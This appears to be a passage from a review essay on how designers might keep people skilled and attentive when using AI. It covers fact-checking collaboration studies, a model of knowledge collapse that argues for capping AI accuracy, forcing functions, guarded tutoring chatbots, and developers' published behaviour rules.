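Lowering accuracy keeps people involved in every case. An alternative is to let the system decide high-confidence cases and give people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested both approaches on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, which estimated the probability that each was true. They could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

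The researchers wanted to know whether garbling would help. Suppose the system gives half of the statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. A designer could garble these figures by reporting 70% for every statement. This would help only if people judged the statements more accurately when they saw 70% every time than when they saw the exact figures, which could happen if a report of 90% made them stop checking.

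In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They checked less when the system was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. But this reduced their accuracy only slightly, and the researchers found no range of probabilities in which garbling would have helped. People's accuracy suffered more because they trusted their own judgement too much. When the system put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better simply to follow it.

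In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged statements under five policies:

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | Exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| System decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI assessment of individual cases | 74.7% |
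| System decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact probability | 74.9% |

The system would have been right 73.3% of the time if it had decided every case. People therefore improved accuracy, but only when they were restricted to uncertain cases. The three-level report, a mild form of garbling, made no measurable difference.

An earlier version of the paper also recommended automating confident cases and showing people the exact probability for the others. The latest version, from August 2026, keeps this recommendation but finds that showing the probability adds almost nothing once the system decides the confident cases. It also estimates results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with the model's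 help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral factual statements, and they learned the right answer after each one. Agarwal and colleagues accept that garbling could help where effort responds more strongly, and cite Dell'Acqua's experiment as a possible case. Their policy also aims only at accuracy. It leaves people with the difficult cases and no routine ones to practise on, the situation Bainbridge warned about.

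### Changing how confident a system appears

A designer can change how confident a system appears without changing its answers. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou that used this approach. People answered either/or questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether a text was sarcastic, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. For about half the participants, the researchers exaggerated the system's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%. This improved people's accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task.

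The experiment made the system's reports less truthful to increase people's reliance on it. Participants did better as a result, because the system was better than they were at these tasks and they tended to ignore advice that sounded hesitant. Understating the system's confidence to keep them alert would probably have made them do worse.

The benefit might not last. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a designer exaggerated GPT-4o's confidence in their fact-checking task, for example by reporting certainty whenever the true probability was 75% or more. If people took these reports at face value, the predicted accuracy would be 74.7%. If they learned that "certain" often meant 75%, it would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest reports, because they would adjust for the exaggeration but still lack the information it hid. A later section on philosophical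 arguments discusses whether it is acceptable to mislead users in this way.

### Whether people and systems do better together

Lowering accuracy makes sense only if attentive people add enough to make up for the worse system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was particularly clear in decision tasks.

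This average is a reason to doubt that a typical organisation would gain from a weaker system. If the software already performs better alone than with a reviewer, making it less accurate is unlikely to be the best remedy. But the average covers very different tasks, and most of the experiments predate current language models.

Some other studies have found combinations that beat both. Qi and Wang cite a demand planning study by Brau and colleagues (2024), in which well-designed collaboration did substantially better than either machine learning alone or the usual practice of having planners adjust forecasts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, but reviewers who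 used it generally did better than either. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. A less accurate assistant might have made them more careful, but it would also have given them correct advice less often.

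## Capping AI accuracy across an economy to protect shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that very accurate AI advice could leave a whole society worse off, because people who get it learn less themselves, and their learning adds to knowledge that everyone shares. A government might therefore do well to cap the accuracy of such advice. Their mathematical model shows how shared knowledge could collapse, but they call it "purely theoretical" and did not calibrate it to data, so it does not show how likely a collapse is.

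### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge applies to everyone in a field, such as how a disease develops or how shares differ from bonds. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or how much risk one investor can bear. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good decision needs both. A doctor who has noted every symptom may be unable to treat the patient if she does not understand the disease.

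People often acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and learns something other engineers could use. Her reward comes from the fix. If she explains the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions, nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. In the model, each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

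In this model, agentic AI is a system that advises a user on her own case. It replaces the part of learning that rewards her, so she makes less effort to learn. As a result, she also contributes less to general knowledge, which the AI does not make up for.

### The equations

Each person estimates two quantities, one describing the general state of her field and one describing her own case. An estimate is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means smaller errors. G(x) is the probability that an estimate with precision x is right, which is about 38% at a precision of 0.25, 68% at 1 and 95% at 4. Leaving out a constant, a person's expected payoff is:

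U = Δ_G × G(X) + Δ_X × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

X is the precision of general knowledge, which she shares with her community, and Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case. Δ_G is the value of getting only the general part right, and Δ_X is the additional value of getting both right. In the model, getting only her own case right is worth nothing, so the equation has no term for it. The last term is the cost of her effort, e, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply that cost rises.

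Her knowledge of her own case is the sum of what she knew already, what she learns through effort, and what the AI tells her:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ_A

Here σ² is the variance of individual cases, λ_I is how much she learns about her own case per unit of effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained her:

e^(α−1) = Δ_X × G(X) × λ_I × g(Y)

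The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and the right side is the reward for it. g(Y) is the rate at which G(Y) rises with Y. It gets smaller as Y grows, so better AI advice reduces the reward and she works less. Better general knowledge increases G(X), which makes her own learning more useful, so she works more.

General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this law of motion:

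1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G × I × e) + Σ²

The term I measures how many people pool what they learn, and λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less reliable. Suppose the stock of shared knowledge, X, is 1 and Σ² is 0.5. If people's efforts add 1 in total each period, X stays at 1. If AI advice halves their contribution, X falls to 0.86 in the next period. If they contribute nothing, it falls to 0.67, 0.5 and then 0.4 over the next three periods.

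### Why an elasticity above 4 matters

The elasticity of effort is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In this model it equals 1/(α − 1). If α is 2, the elasticity is 1, and halving the reward halves the effort. If α is 1.2, the elasticity is 5, and halving the reward cuts effort to 1/32 of its original level.

Whether general knowledge can collapse permanently depends on how people respond when little of it is left. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. If people are making just enough effort to maintain a small stock and it falls to a quarter of its size, maintaining it then takes only a sixteenth of the effort, while the reward for effort falls by half.

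| α | Elasticity | Effort needed, compared with before | Effort people make | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/2 | Recovers |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | Borderline |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1/16 | 1/32 | Keeps falling |

Above an elasticity of 4, general knowledge can therefore collapse to zero and stay there, because once it has fallen far enough, people do too little to stop it falling further. Below 4, it eventually recovers from any level above zero.

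There is no stable collapse when α is 2, but very accurate AI can still do harm. As the advice improves, general knowledge settles at a lower level, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the benefit of better advice. A cap on accuracy could therefore improve welfare even where collapse is not a danger.

### What happens as AI advice improves

When the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is not too precise, general knowledge has a tipping point. A community settles at a high level of general knowledge if it starts above that point and ends up with none if it starts below. More precise AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level, until the two meet at a precision called the collapse threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level.

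The table gives an example of the long-run results, found by solving the equations for invented values. Here α is 1.2, I is 1,000,000, Σ² is 0.25, Δ_G is 0, and the other constants are 1. The community starts with plenty of general knowledge.

| Precision of AI advice | General knowledge right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 78% | 74% |
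| 0.9 | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| 1.4 | 75% | 88% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 89% | 54% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 89% | 0% |

(The cost of effort is negligible with these values, so the last column is also the average payoff.)

Results are best when the AI's precision is about 0.92, and the collapse threshold is about 1.52. Just below the threshold, general knowledge is still right about half the time. A slight further improvement in the AI eventually destroys general knowledge, while the AI's advice about individual cases remains as good as before.

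Acemoglu and colleagues also calculate the ratio of the best precision to the collapse threshold as the pooling of knowledge grows without limit. The ratio tends to 1/α, or about 83% when α is 1.2. This limit is a poor guide to how close a regulator could safely go, because the ratio approaches it very slowly. In the example, the best precision is only about 60% of the threshold when I is a million, and about 75% when I is a trillion.

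### A temporary halt and a permanent cap

The regulator in the paper cannot improve the AI, but it can garble the advice by adding random noise. If the noise has precision κ, the advice that reaches people has this precision:

1/(1/τ_A + 1/κ)

In the example, an AI system with a precision of 1.6 (an error variance of 0.625) would eventually destroy general knowledge. Adding noise with a variance of about 0.49 would reduce its precision to 0.9, close to the best level.

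The proposed policy has two phases. While general knowledge is scarce, the regulator blocks all agentic advice. People then have to find things out for themselves, which rebuilds the stock of knowledge as quickly as possible. Once the stock is large enough to survive under a permanent cap, the regulator allows advice again but limits its precision to the optimal level. If the available AI is less precise than that, the cap has no effect.

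Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no other policy that eventually settles on a constant cap does better. But they compare policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a temporary halt don't affect the comparison, however long the halt lasts. People who went without good medical advice for ten years would surely object to leaving those losses out. The researchers also assume that general knowledge could recover without AI. If it had fallen too low to recover, a halt would achieve nothing.

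*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the economists' research centre, the MIT Stone Center, describes a two-phase policy of a halt and a cap on AI accuracy as necessary in general. The paper itself makes the weaker claim that the halt is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains. In the example, a cap of 0.9 would be enough on its own unless general knowledge was right less than about 4% of the time.

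### Pooling knowledge instead

A cap protects general knowledge by taking useful advice away from people, but better pooling (a larger I) protects it without doing so. What each person learns reaches more people, so general knowledge improves, which makes it more worthwhile for people to study their own cases. In the model, better pooling raises the collapse threshold, and it always increases welfare if the community is at the high level of knowledge. The MIT Stone Center gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of pooling.

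To compare the two remedies in the same example, suppose the available AI has a precision of 1.6, just past the collapse threshold, but general knowledge has not yet fallen far.

| Response | Both right in the long run |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% |
| Cap precision at 0.9 | 77% |
| Double the pooling, with no cap | 67% |
| Increase the pooling tenfold, with no cap | 82% |

Doubling the pooling prevents the collapse but helps less than the cap. A tenfold increase helps more than the cap, and adding the best possible cap as well would gain less than half a percentage point.

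Pooling has fewer drawbacks in the model partly because the model leaves out the money and work it requires. Journals and repositories need funding, and forums depend on volunteers, who may be the people most likely to turn to AI instead. Fetzer's *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* proposes that universities, public agencies and civic bodies take on some of this work by checking claims, keeping them open to challenge, and rewarding people for verifying knowledge as well as for producing something new.

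### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own seems too strong. Someone who follows a navigation app can reach her destination without knowing the city. An agent that completes a tax return may also demand less understanding from its user than a system that only advises her. If getting her own case right had a value of its own, Δ_I, her reward for a little more effort would be:

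(Δ_I + Δ_X × G(X)) × λ_I × g(Y)

This is greater than zero even when general knowledge is gone, so people would still make some effort, and what they learned would start to rebuild it. General knowledge might settle at a very low level, but it could not stay at zero.

The basic model also assumes that agentic AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to any biologist. AI could also increase what people contribute, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

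Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate some of this in their extensions. In one, AI also helps to pool knowledge, and its contribution grows by a factor of e^η with each additional unit of precision. They prove that general knowledge still tends to zero as precision increases, provided η is below 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is 1.2, the limit is 2.5, so AI's contribution to pooling could grow about twelvefold with each unit of precision without preventing the loss. If α is 2, the limit is 0.5, and the proof no longer applies once the contribution grows by about 65% per unit.

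Another extension lets AI produce new general knowledge by itself. The paper suggests this is realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games, searches for better algorithms, and formal mathematical proofs. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better agentic advice still reduces it. But this extension holds the AI's output of new knowledge constant as its advice improves. If that output grew too, general knowledge could increase.

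A further extension loosens the link between the two kinds of learning by making contributions to general knowledge depend on e^β instead of effort, e. A stable collapse then requires an elasticity above 4/β. If contributions fall only half as fast as effort in percentage terms (β = 0.5), the elasticity has to exceed 8.

In the model, each period also brings a new group of people who all respond to the same reward in the same way. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include experienced people who maintain knowledge for others. She compares them to grandmothers, who help raise children after their own childbearing years. AI advice would not discourage such people, because they are not working for the reward it replaces. She points out that their steady contribution has the same mathematical effect as AI that produces new knowledge, so general knowledge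 could no longer fall to zero.

Her objection makes a large difference in the numerical example. Suppose a few experts add 0.01 to general knowledge in every period, whatever the AI does. That is less than a thousandth of what the whole community contributes when AI precision is 0.9. With an AI precision of 1.6, general knowledge would then be right 46% of the time instead of never, and people would get both parts right 41% of the time. The experts would prevent complete collapse, but there is still a case for a cap because people could get both parts right 77% of the time with one.

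Robbins likens garbling to spoiling the food supply so that children have to forage. She would rather create posts for senior practitioners who check and correct what AI systems produce. But her proposal depends on having enough experts, and they could run out if beginners stop learning, as in Ide's model.

Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the model's fixed division of knowledge into two kinds. The model includes the knowledge people lose but leaves out new skills, such as framing a problem for an AI system and judging its answer. They note that earlier fears about writing, printing and calculators proved exaggerated, which is a reason for caution about the current fear about AI. But they accept that agentic AI may be different, because it can replace reasoning itself, not only the storage of its results.

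### What data could test the model

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity that determines whether a stable collapse is possible. An elasticity above 4 would mean a very strong response, with a 10% lower reward reducing effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI advice is good. People may reduce their effort much more where nobody monitors it and they value it only for the immediate result.

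To measure how effort responds to its reward, Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying teams or firms that introduce AI assistants at different times. Researchers could count public contributions, such as documentation and shared solutions, and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this measure would be indirect, because it would show how contributions respond to AI, whereas the model's critical value of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward. Researchers would therefore also need to know how much AI had reduced the reward.

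There is some evidence for one step in the argument, that people contribute less to shared knowledge once AI is available. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and internal company wikis. That would still be a loss for programmers who cannot read them, unless AI developers learn from the private material and pass it on.

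Kallel and El Louadi describe a decline in the quality of AI advice as their model's most distinctive prediction, but this does not follow from the paper's equations, which fix the precision of the advice, τ_A. In the model, the advice remains accurate and people lose the ability to use it. Testing AI systems for errors would therefore miss the problem, and researchers would have to test what people know and how well they decide.

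*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a separate model in which the AI itself does get worse. Developers train new systems on material that older systems produced, so quality falls as more people use AI. In one illustration, people work in pairs and share the benefit. Working by hand costs each person 2 units, and using AI costs 1.5. Without AI, everyone works by hand and gains 2.5 units on average. When AI is available, half end up using it and the average gain falls to 2.25, even though each person acts in their own interest. This supports the general idea that individually sensible use of AI can leave everyone worse off, but it is not evidence for the mechanism in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

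### Who could measure and enforce a cap

In the model, a regulator knows exactly how precise AI advice is. A real regulator would have to compare advice with the right answer in many cases, and often nobody knows the right answer. For example, it is hard to say in hindsight how much risk an investor should have taken. Accuracy also varies with the task, so a system that meets the cap on tax questions might exceed it on medical ones.

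The cap should apply only to advice about individual cases, because better general knowledge encourages people to learn. But a chatbot can explain how a disease develops and recommend a treatment in the same reply. A regulator that reduced the quality of both would weaken the general knowledge that, according to the model, it should protect.

Users might also be able to remove the noise. In the numerical example, the regulator lowers a system's precision from 1.6 to 0.9. If the system adds new noise to each answer, a user who asks the same question ten times and averages the answers raises the precision to about 1.48. The regulator could require the system to add the same noise whenever a question is repeated, but people could still compare answers from several suppliers.

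Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer gains from making its own product worse, and that one that did so alone would lose customers to rivals. A cap would therefore have to be compulsory. They think an international agreement would be very difficult, because accuracy is hard to define and countries have only weak ways to check whether others comply.

Whether one country would benefit from acting alone depends on how much knowledge it shares with other countries. In the model, people belong to separate communities that share knowledge only among themselves. If a country were such a community, it would gain from a well-chosen cap whatever its neighbours did. In practice, much medical and technical knowledge crosses borders. A country that acted alone would then be the only one to receive worse advice, while countries without a cap would share the benefit.

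Leading AI countries may have further reasons to resist reforms that protect shared knowledge. Fetzer argues that the United States and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom specialise in finance, media, advertising and other businesses that profit from context-specific information. Such reforms, he argues, would reduce those profits and American power abroad. He does not estimate how much either country would lose.

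Kallel and El Louadi think rules for individual sectors are more practical, since several professions already restrict how their members may give advice. They also suggest warnings like those on medicines, which would be easier to introduce than a cap. Sector rules would also fit the model, because the best precision differs between fields. But a cap would probably be easiest to enforce in professions with licences and compulsory training, where people are least likely to stop learning.

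## Withholding or delaying answers so that people think first

A designer can delay a system's answers, or show only part of them at a time, without making the advice worse for everyone as an accuracy cap does. Thinking about a case first may make people more likely to notice when the system is wrong, and it also gives them practice. Researchers have mostly tested these two benefits separately. In studies of decision-making, they measure how often people accept wrong suggestions. In studies of learning, they take the system away and test what people can do alone.

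### Ways to hold back an answer

The benefits office could hold back its software's answers in several ways:

- **Deciding first.** The officer reads the claim and enters her own decision. The software then shows its decision, and she can keep hers or change it.
- **Waiting.** She opens the file, and the software shows its decision only after, say, 30 seconds. She has time to form a view, though nothing forces her to.
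- **Asking.** The software shows nothing until she clicks a button. She may settle easy claims without clicking it.
- **Hints.** The software points out that a payslip does not match the declared income, and she works out what follows.
- **Fading help.** A recruit gets full answers at first, then hints, then no help with the kinds of claim she handles well. If she starts making mistakes, the help returns.

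Forcing functions that make the officer decide first, wait for the answer or ask for it all give her the full answer in the end. Hints and gradually reduced help are methods from teaching, and with them she may have to finish the work without ever seeing the answer.

All of these are easy to get round. The officer can enter a careless first decision, read her email during the wait, click the button at once, or keep asking for hints until they add up to the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older tutoring software in which learners who did this tended to learn less.

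### The experiment on forcing functions

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

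Some participants had no AI, and some used one of two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these designs also showed the system's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing functions made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was supposedly processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. Most of the analysis pools the forcing functions because the researchers found no significant differences between them.

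| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions cut over-reliance on the AI by a quarter for the choice of ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, people who used forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. For the whole replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

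Forcing functions also did not make people more accurate overall. Going by the averages, in 100 questions people with them picked about five more correct ingredients on the 25 where the AI was wrong, and about four fewer on the 75 where it was right. An office would gain much from this only if accepting bad advice did far more harm than rejecting good advice. A 30-second wait on each of 400 files would also take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

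Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average differences were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64). They also wanted to use them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found that higher trust and liking went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. This might partly be because someone who trusts AI in general will probably both rate it highly and follow its mistakes.

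Forcing functions may also help some people more than others. The researchers measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of whole replacements that people got right from 2% to 11% among those with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a difference that was not significant. Both groups improved by about the same amount on the simpler choice of ingredient. So people with a low need for cognition did think harder, but perhaps not hard enough to get the whole replacement right.

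The task took about 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still use the pause to think after a hundred files. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which is a reason to doubt that they would. Deciding first does not fully protect people either. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered before they saw the assistant's advice, and some still abandoned correct answers.

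An organisation could save time by interrupting people only where an error is likely. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture had people write company summaries with a language model. The tool highlighted the model's text in different colours, such as orange for possibly untrue statements, and listed points the model had left out. With two kinds of highlighting, people checked the text more carefully and found more errors and omissions, without taking much longer. They were no more likely to report that the highlighting had made them more accurate, so users' opinions may be a poor way to judge such designs. Stackpole gives no figures for the effects.

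### A chatbot that guards its answers

Programs that give hints aim instead to leave people able to do the work alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Ordinary access to GPT-4 helped students with practice problems but hurt their performance in the exam. The students had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

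One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The guarded version prevented most of the harm. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice but no better in the exam, so most of their advantage depended on having the tutor. Maier and colleagues note that the students who used GPT Base did not realise they had done worse in the exam.

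The trial does not show that withholding answers made the difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university, GPT Tutor also included input from teachers. GPT Base did not, and it often gave wrong answers. A version that gave correct, well-explained answers straight away might have done less harm than GPT Base, but the researchers did not test one.

### Showing people how they use the assistant

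Maier and colleagues wanted to reduce the harm without withholding answers. In August 2026 they had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. Four of the five groups had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only when asked.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short comment generated by a language model. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. Others earned points for correct answers, with more points for doing more themselves: 10 if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no monetary value.

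| Group | People | Practice problems where they asked for the whole answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone asked for a whole answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about half (1.51). The evidence for both effects is weak because the researchers used one-sided tests and the 95% confidence intervals (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) reach 1, which means no effect. The feedback seemed to work mainly by breaking a habit. People who had just asked for a whole answer asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

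The reward had no significant effect on requests for whole answers or on test results. It made people use the assistant less overall, even though they lost no points for asking for guidance. A cash reward might work better, but it could also discourage people from asking questions that would help them learn.

People with the plain assistant did almost as well on the test as people with no AI, but in similar fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, people did worse after using an assistant. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer was enough to discourage people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of the people with the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most of the AI users in one of Liu's experiments mainly wanted answers. Another possible reason is that Maier's participants knew from the start that they would take a test alone, while Liu and colleagues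 removed the assistant without warning.

### Help that depends on what the learner can do

Fading help requires a system to judge when a person can manage without it. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, propose a method for tasks such as driving, where a person and a computer share the controls. In ordinary shared control, the car follows a mixture of the two:

control = α × computer + (1 − α) × learner

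Here α is the level of help, from 0 to 1. The new method adds an estimate, φ, of how much a learner could gain from practising in a given situation. It compares how well learners do from that point with help and without it, and scales the difference to between 0 and 1. If a bend is so easy that they manage alone, or so hard that they fail even with help, φ is low. The computer steers the learner towards situations where φ is high, while also trying to complete the task well, and reduces its help when she gets there:

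α′ = α × (1 − φ)

If the normal level of help is 0.8, it falls to 0.6 when φ is 0.25 and to 0.2 when φ is 0.75. The learner therefore has the most control where she is likely to learn the most.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing circuit and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people used the new method, ten used ordinary shared control, and ten practised alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

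On the circuit, people who had used the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of people who had used the new method. In the parking task, the new method showed its clearest benefit when the car started from an unfamiliar angle, producing more than seven times the improvement of ordinary shared control.

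With only ten people in each group, these ratios are very uncertain, and a ratio can be large simply because the comparison group hardly improved. The researchers also did not test whether help should fade as an individual improves. They estimated φ beforehand from other novice drivers and kept it fixed throughout each one-hour session. They updated it during training only for simulated learners in a spacecraft-landing game, who then landed better on their own than those who had never had help.

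### Preventing a loss and improving on no AI

Most of these designs do better than ordinary AI help, but that is a low standard if ordinary help does harm. Designs that leave people more capable than they would have been without AI are harder to find.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Maier and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice beat active learning in a classroom.

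| Design | Compared with ordinary AI help | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less over-reliance, similar accuracy overall | More accurate overall, less accurate when the AI was wrong |
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Better exam results | Similar exam results |
| Feedback on use (Maier and colleagues) | Somewhat better test results | Similar test results |
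| New shared control, racing (Srivastava and colleagues) | Larger gains in skill | Smaller gains in speed, larger gains in technique, fewer collisions |
| Help written by ChatGPT | Not tested | Larger gains in learning |

(The result for forcing functions concerns decisions people made with the AI's help. The others concern what people could do without it.)

These comparisons depend on what people without AI had instead. In the experiment on help written by ChatGPT, the people without AI had no help and learned almost nothing, so they were easy to outperform. The Turkish students had textbooks and notes, and Maier's participants saw the correct solution after every problem. An AI tutor may be very useful to someone with no teacher but add little for someone who already gets good feedback.

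Whether a design needs to work better than having no AI depends on who is using it. A school can do without a chatbot, so one that leaves exam results unchanged needs some other benefit, such as saving teachers' time. The benefits office has already decided to use its software because it settles claims faster, so a design that stopped officers from losing their skills would be a clear gain even if it taught them nothing new.

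### Learning modes and developers' written rules

Anthropic introduced a learning mode for students using Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed within a few months with study mode for ChatGPT and Guided Learning for Gemini. All three ask guiding questions and support the student's own reasoning, much as GPT Tutor did. The trials above tested the researchers' own designs, so they are only indirect evidence about these products.

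The companies have also published rules for how their assistants should behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines helpfulness as care for people's deeper interests, not as pleasing them or simply following instructions. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude not to encourage reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest, but allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help with learning.

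This is a sensible standard for a single request, but it is hard to apply to a habit. A benefits officer who asks Claude to assess a claim would probably endorse getting the answer, since she has a queue of other claims. After 1,000 such requests she may regret what she has forgotten, and her employer may regret it more. An assistant that sees one conversation at a time has little chance of noticing this. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is a reason not to give hints to someone who has asked for an answer. (A later section discusses whether withholding help is paternalistic.)

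OpenAI gives users' freedom an even more prominent place in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The December 2025 edition ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. To avoid paternalism, the company prefers to make its own guidance easy to override. Under this ranking, a school can build a maths tutor and instruct the model not to reveal answers, even when a student asks for them. The same student could still get the answer by asking ChatGPT directly.

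OpenAI's work on dependence has concentrated on emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and that clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy. An October 2025 addition to the Model Spec discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. These measures do little for someone who keeps up her friendships but can no longer write a report by herself.

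### Whether users and firms would keep the limits

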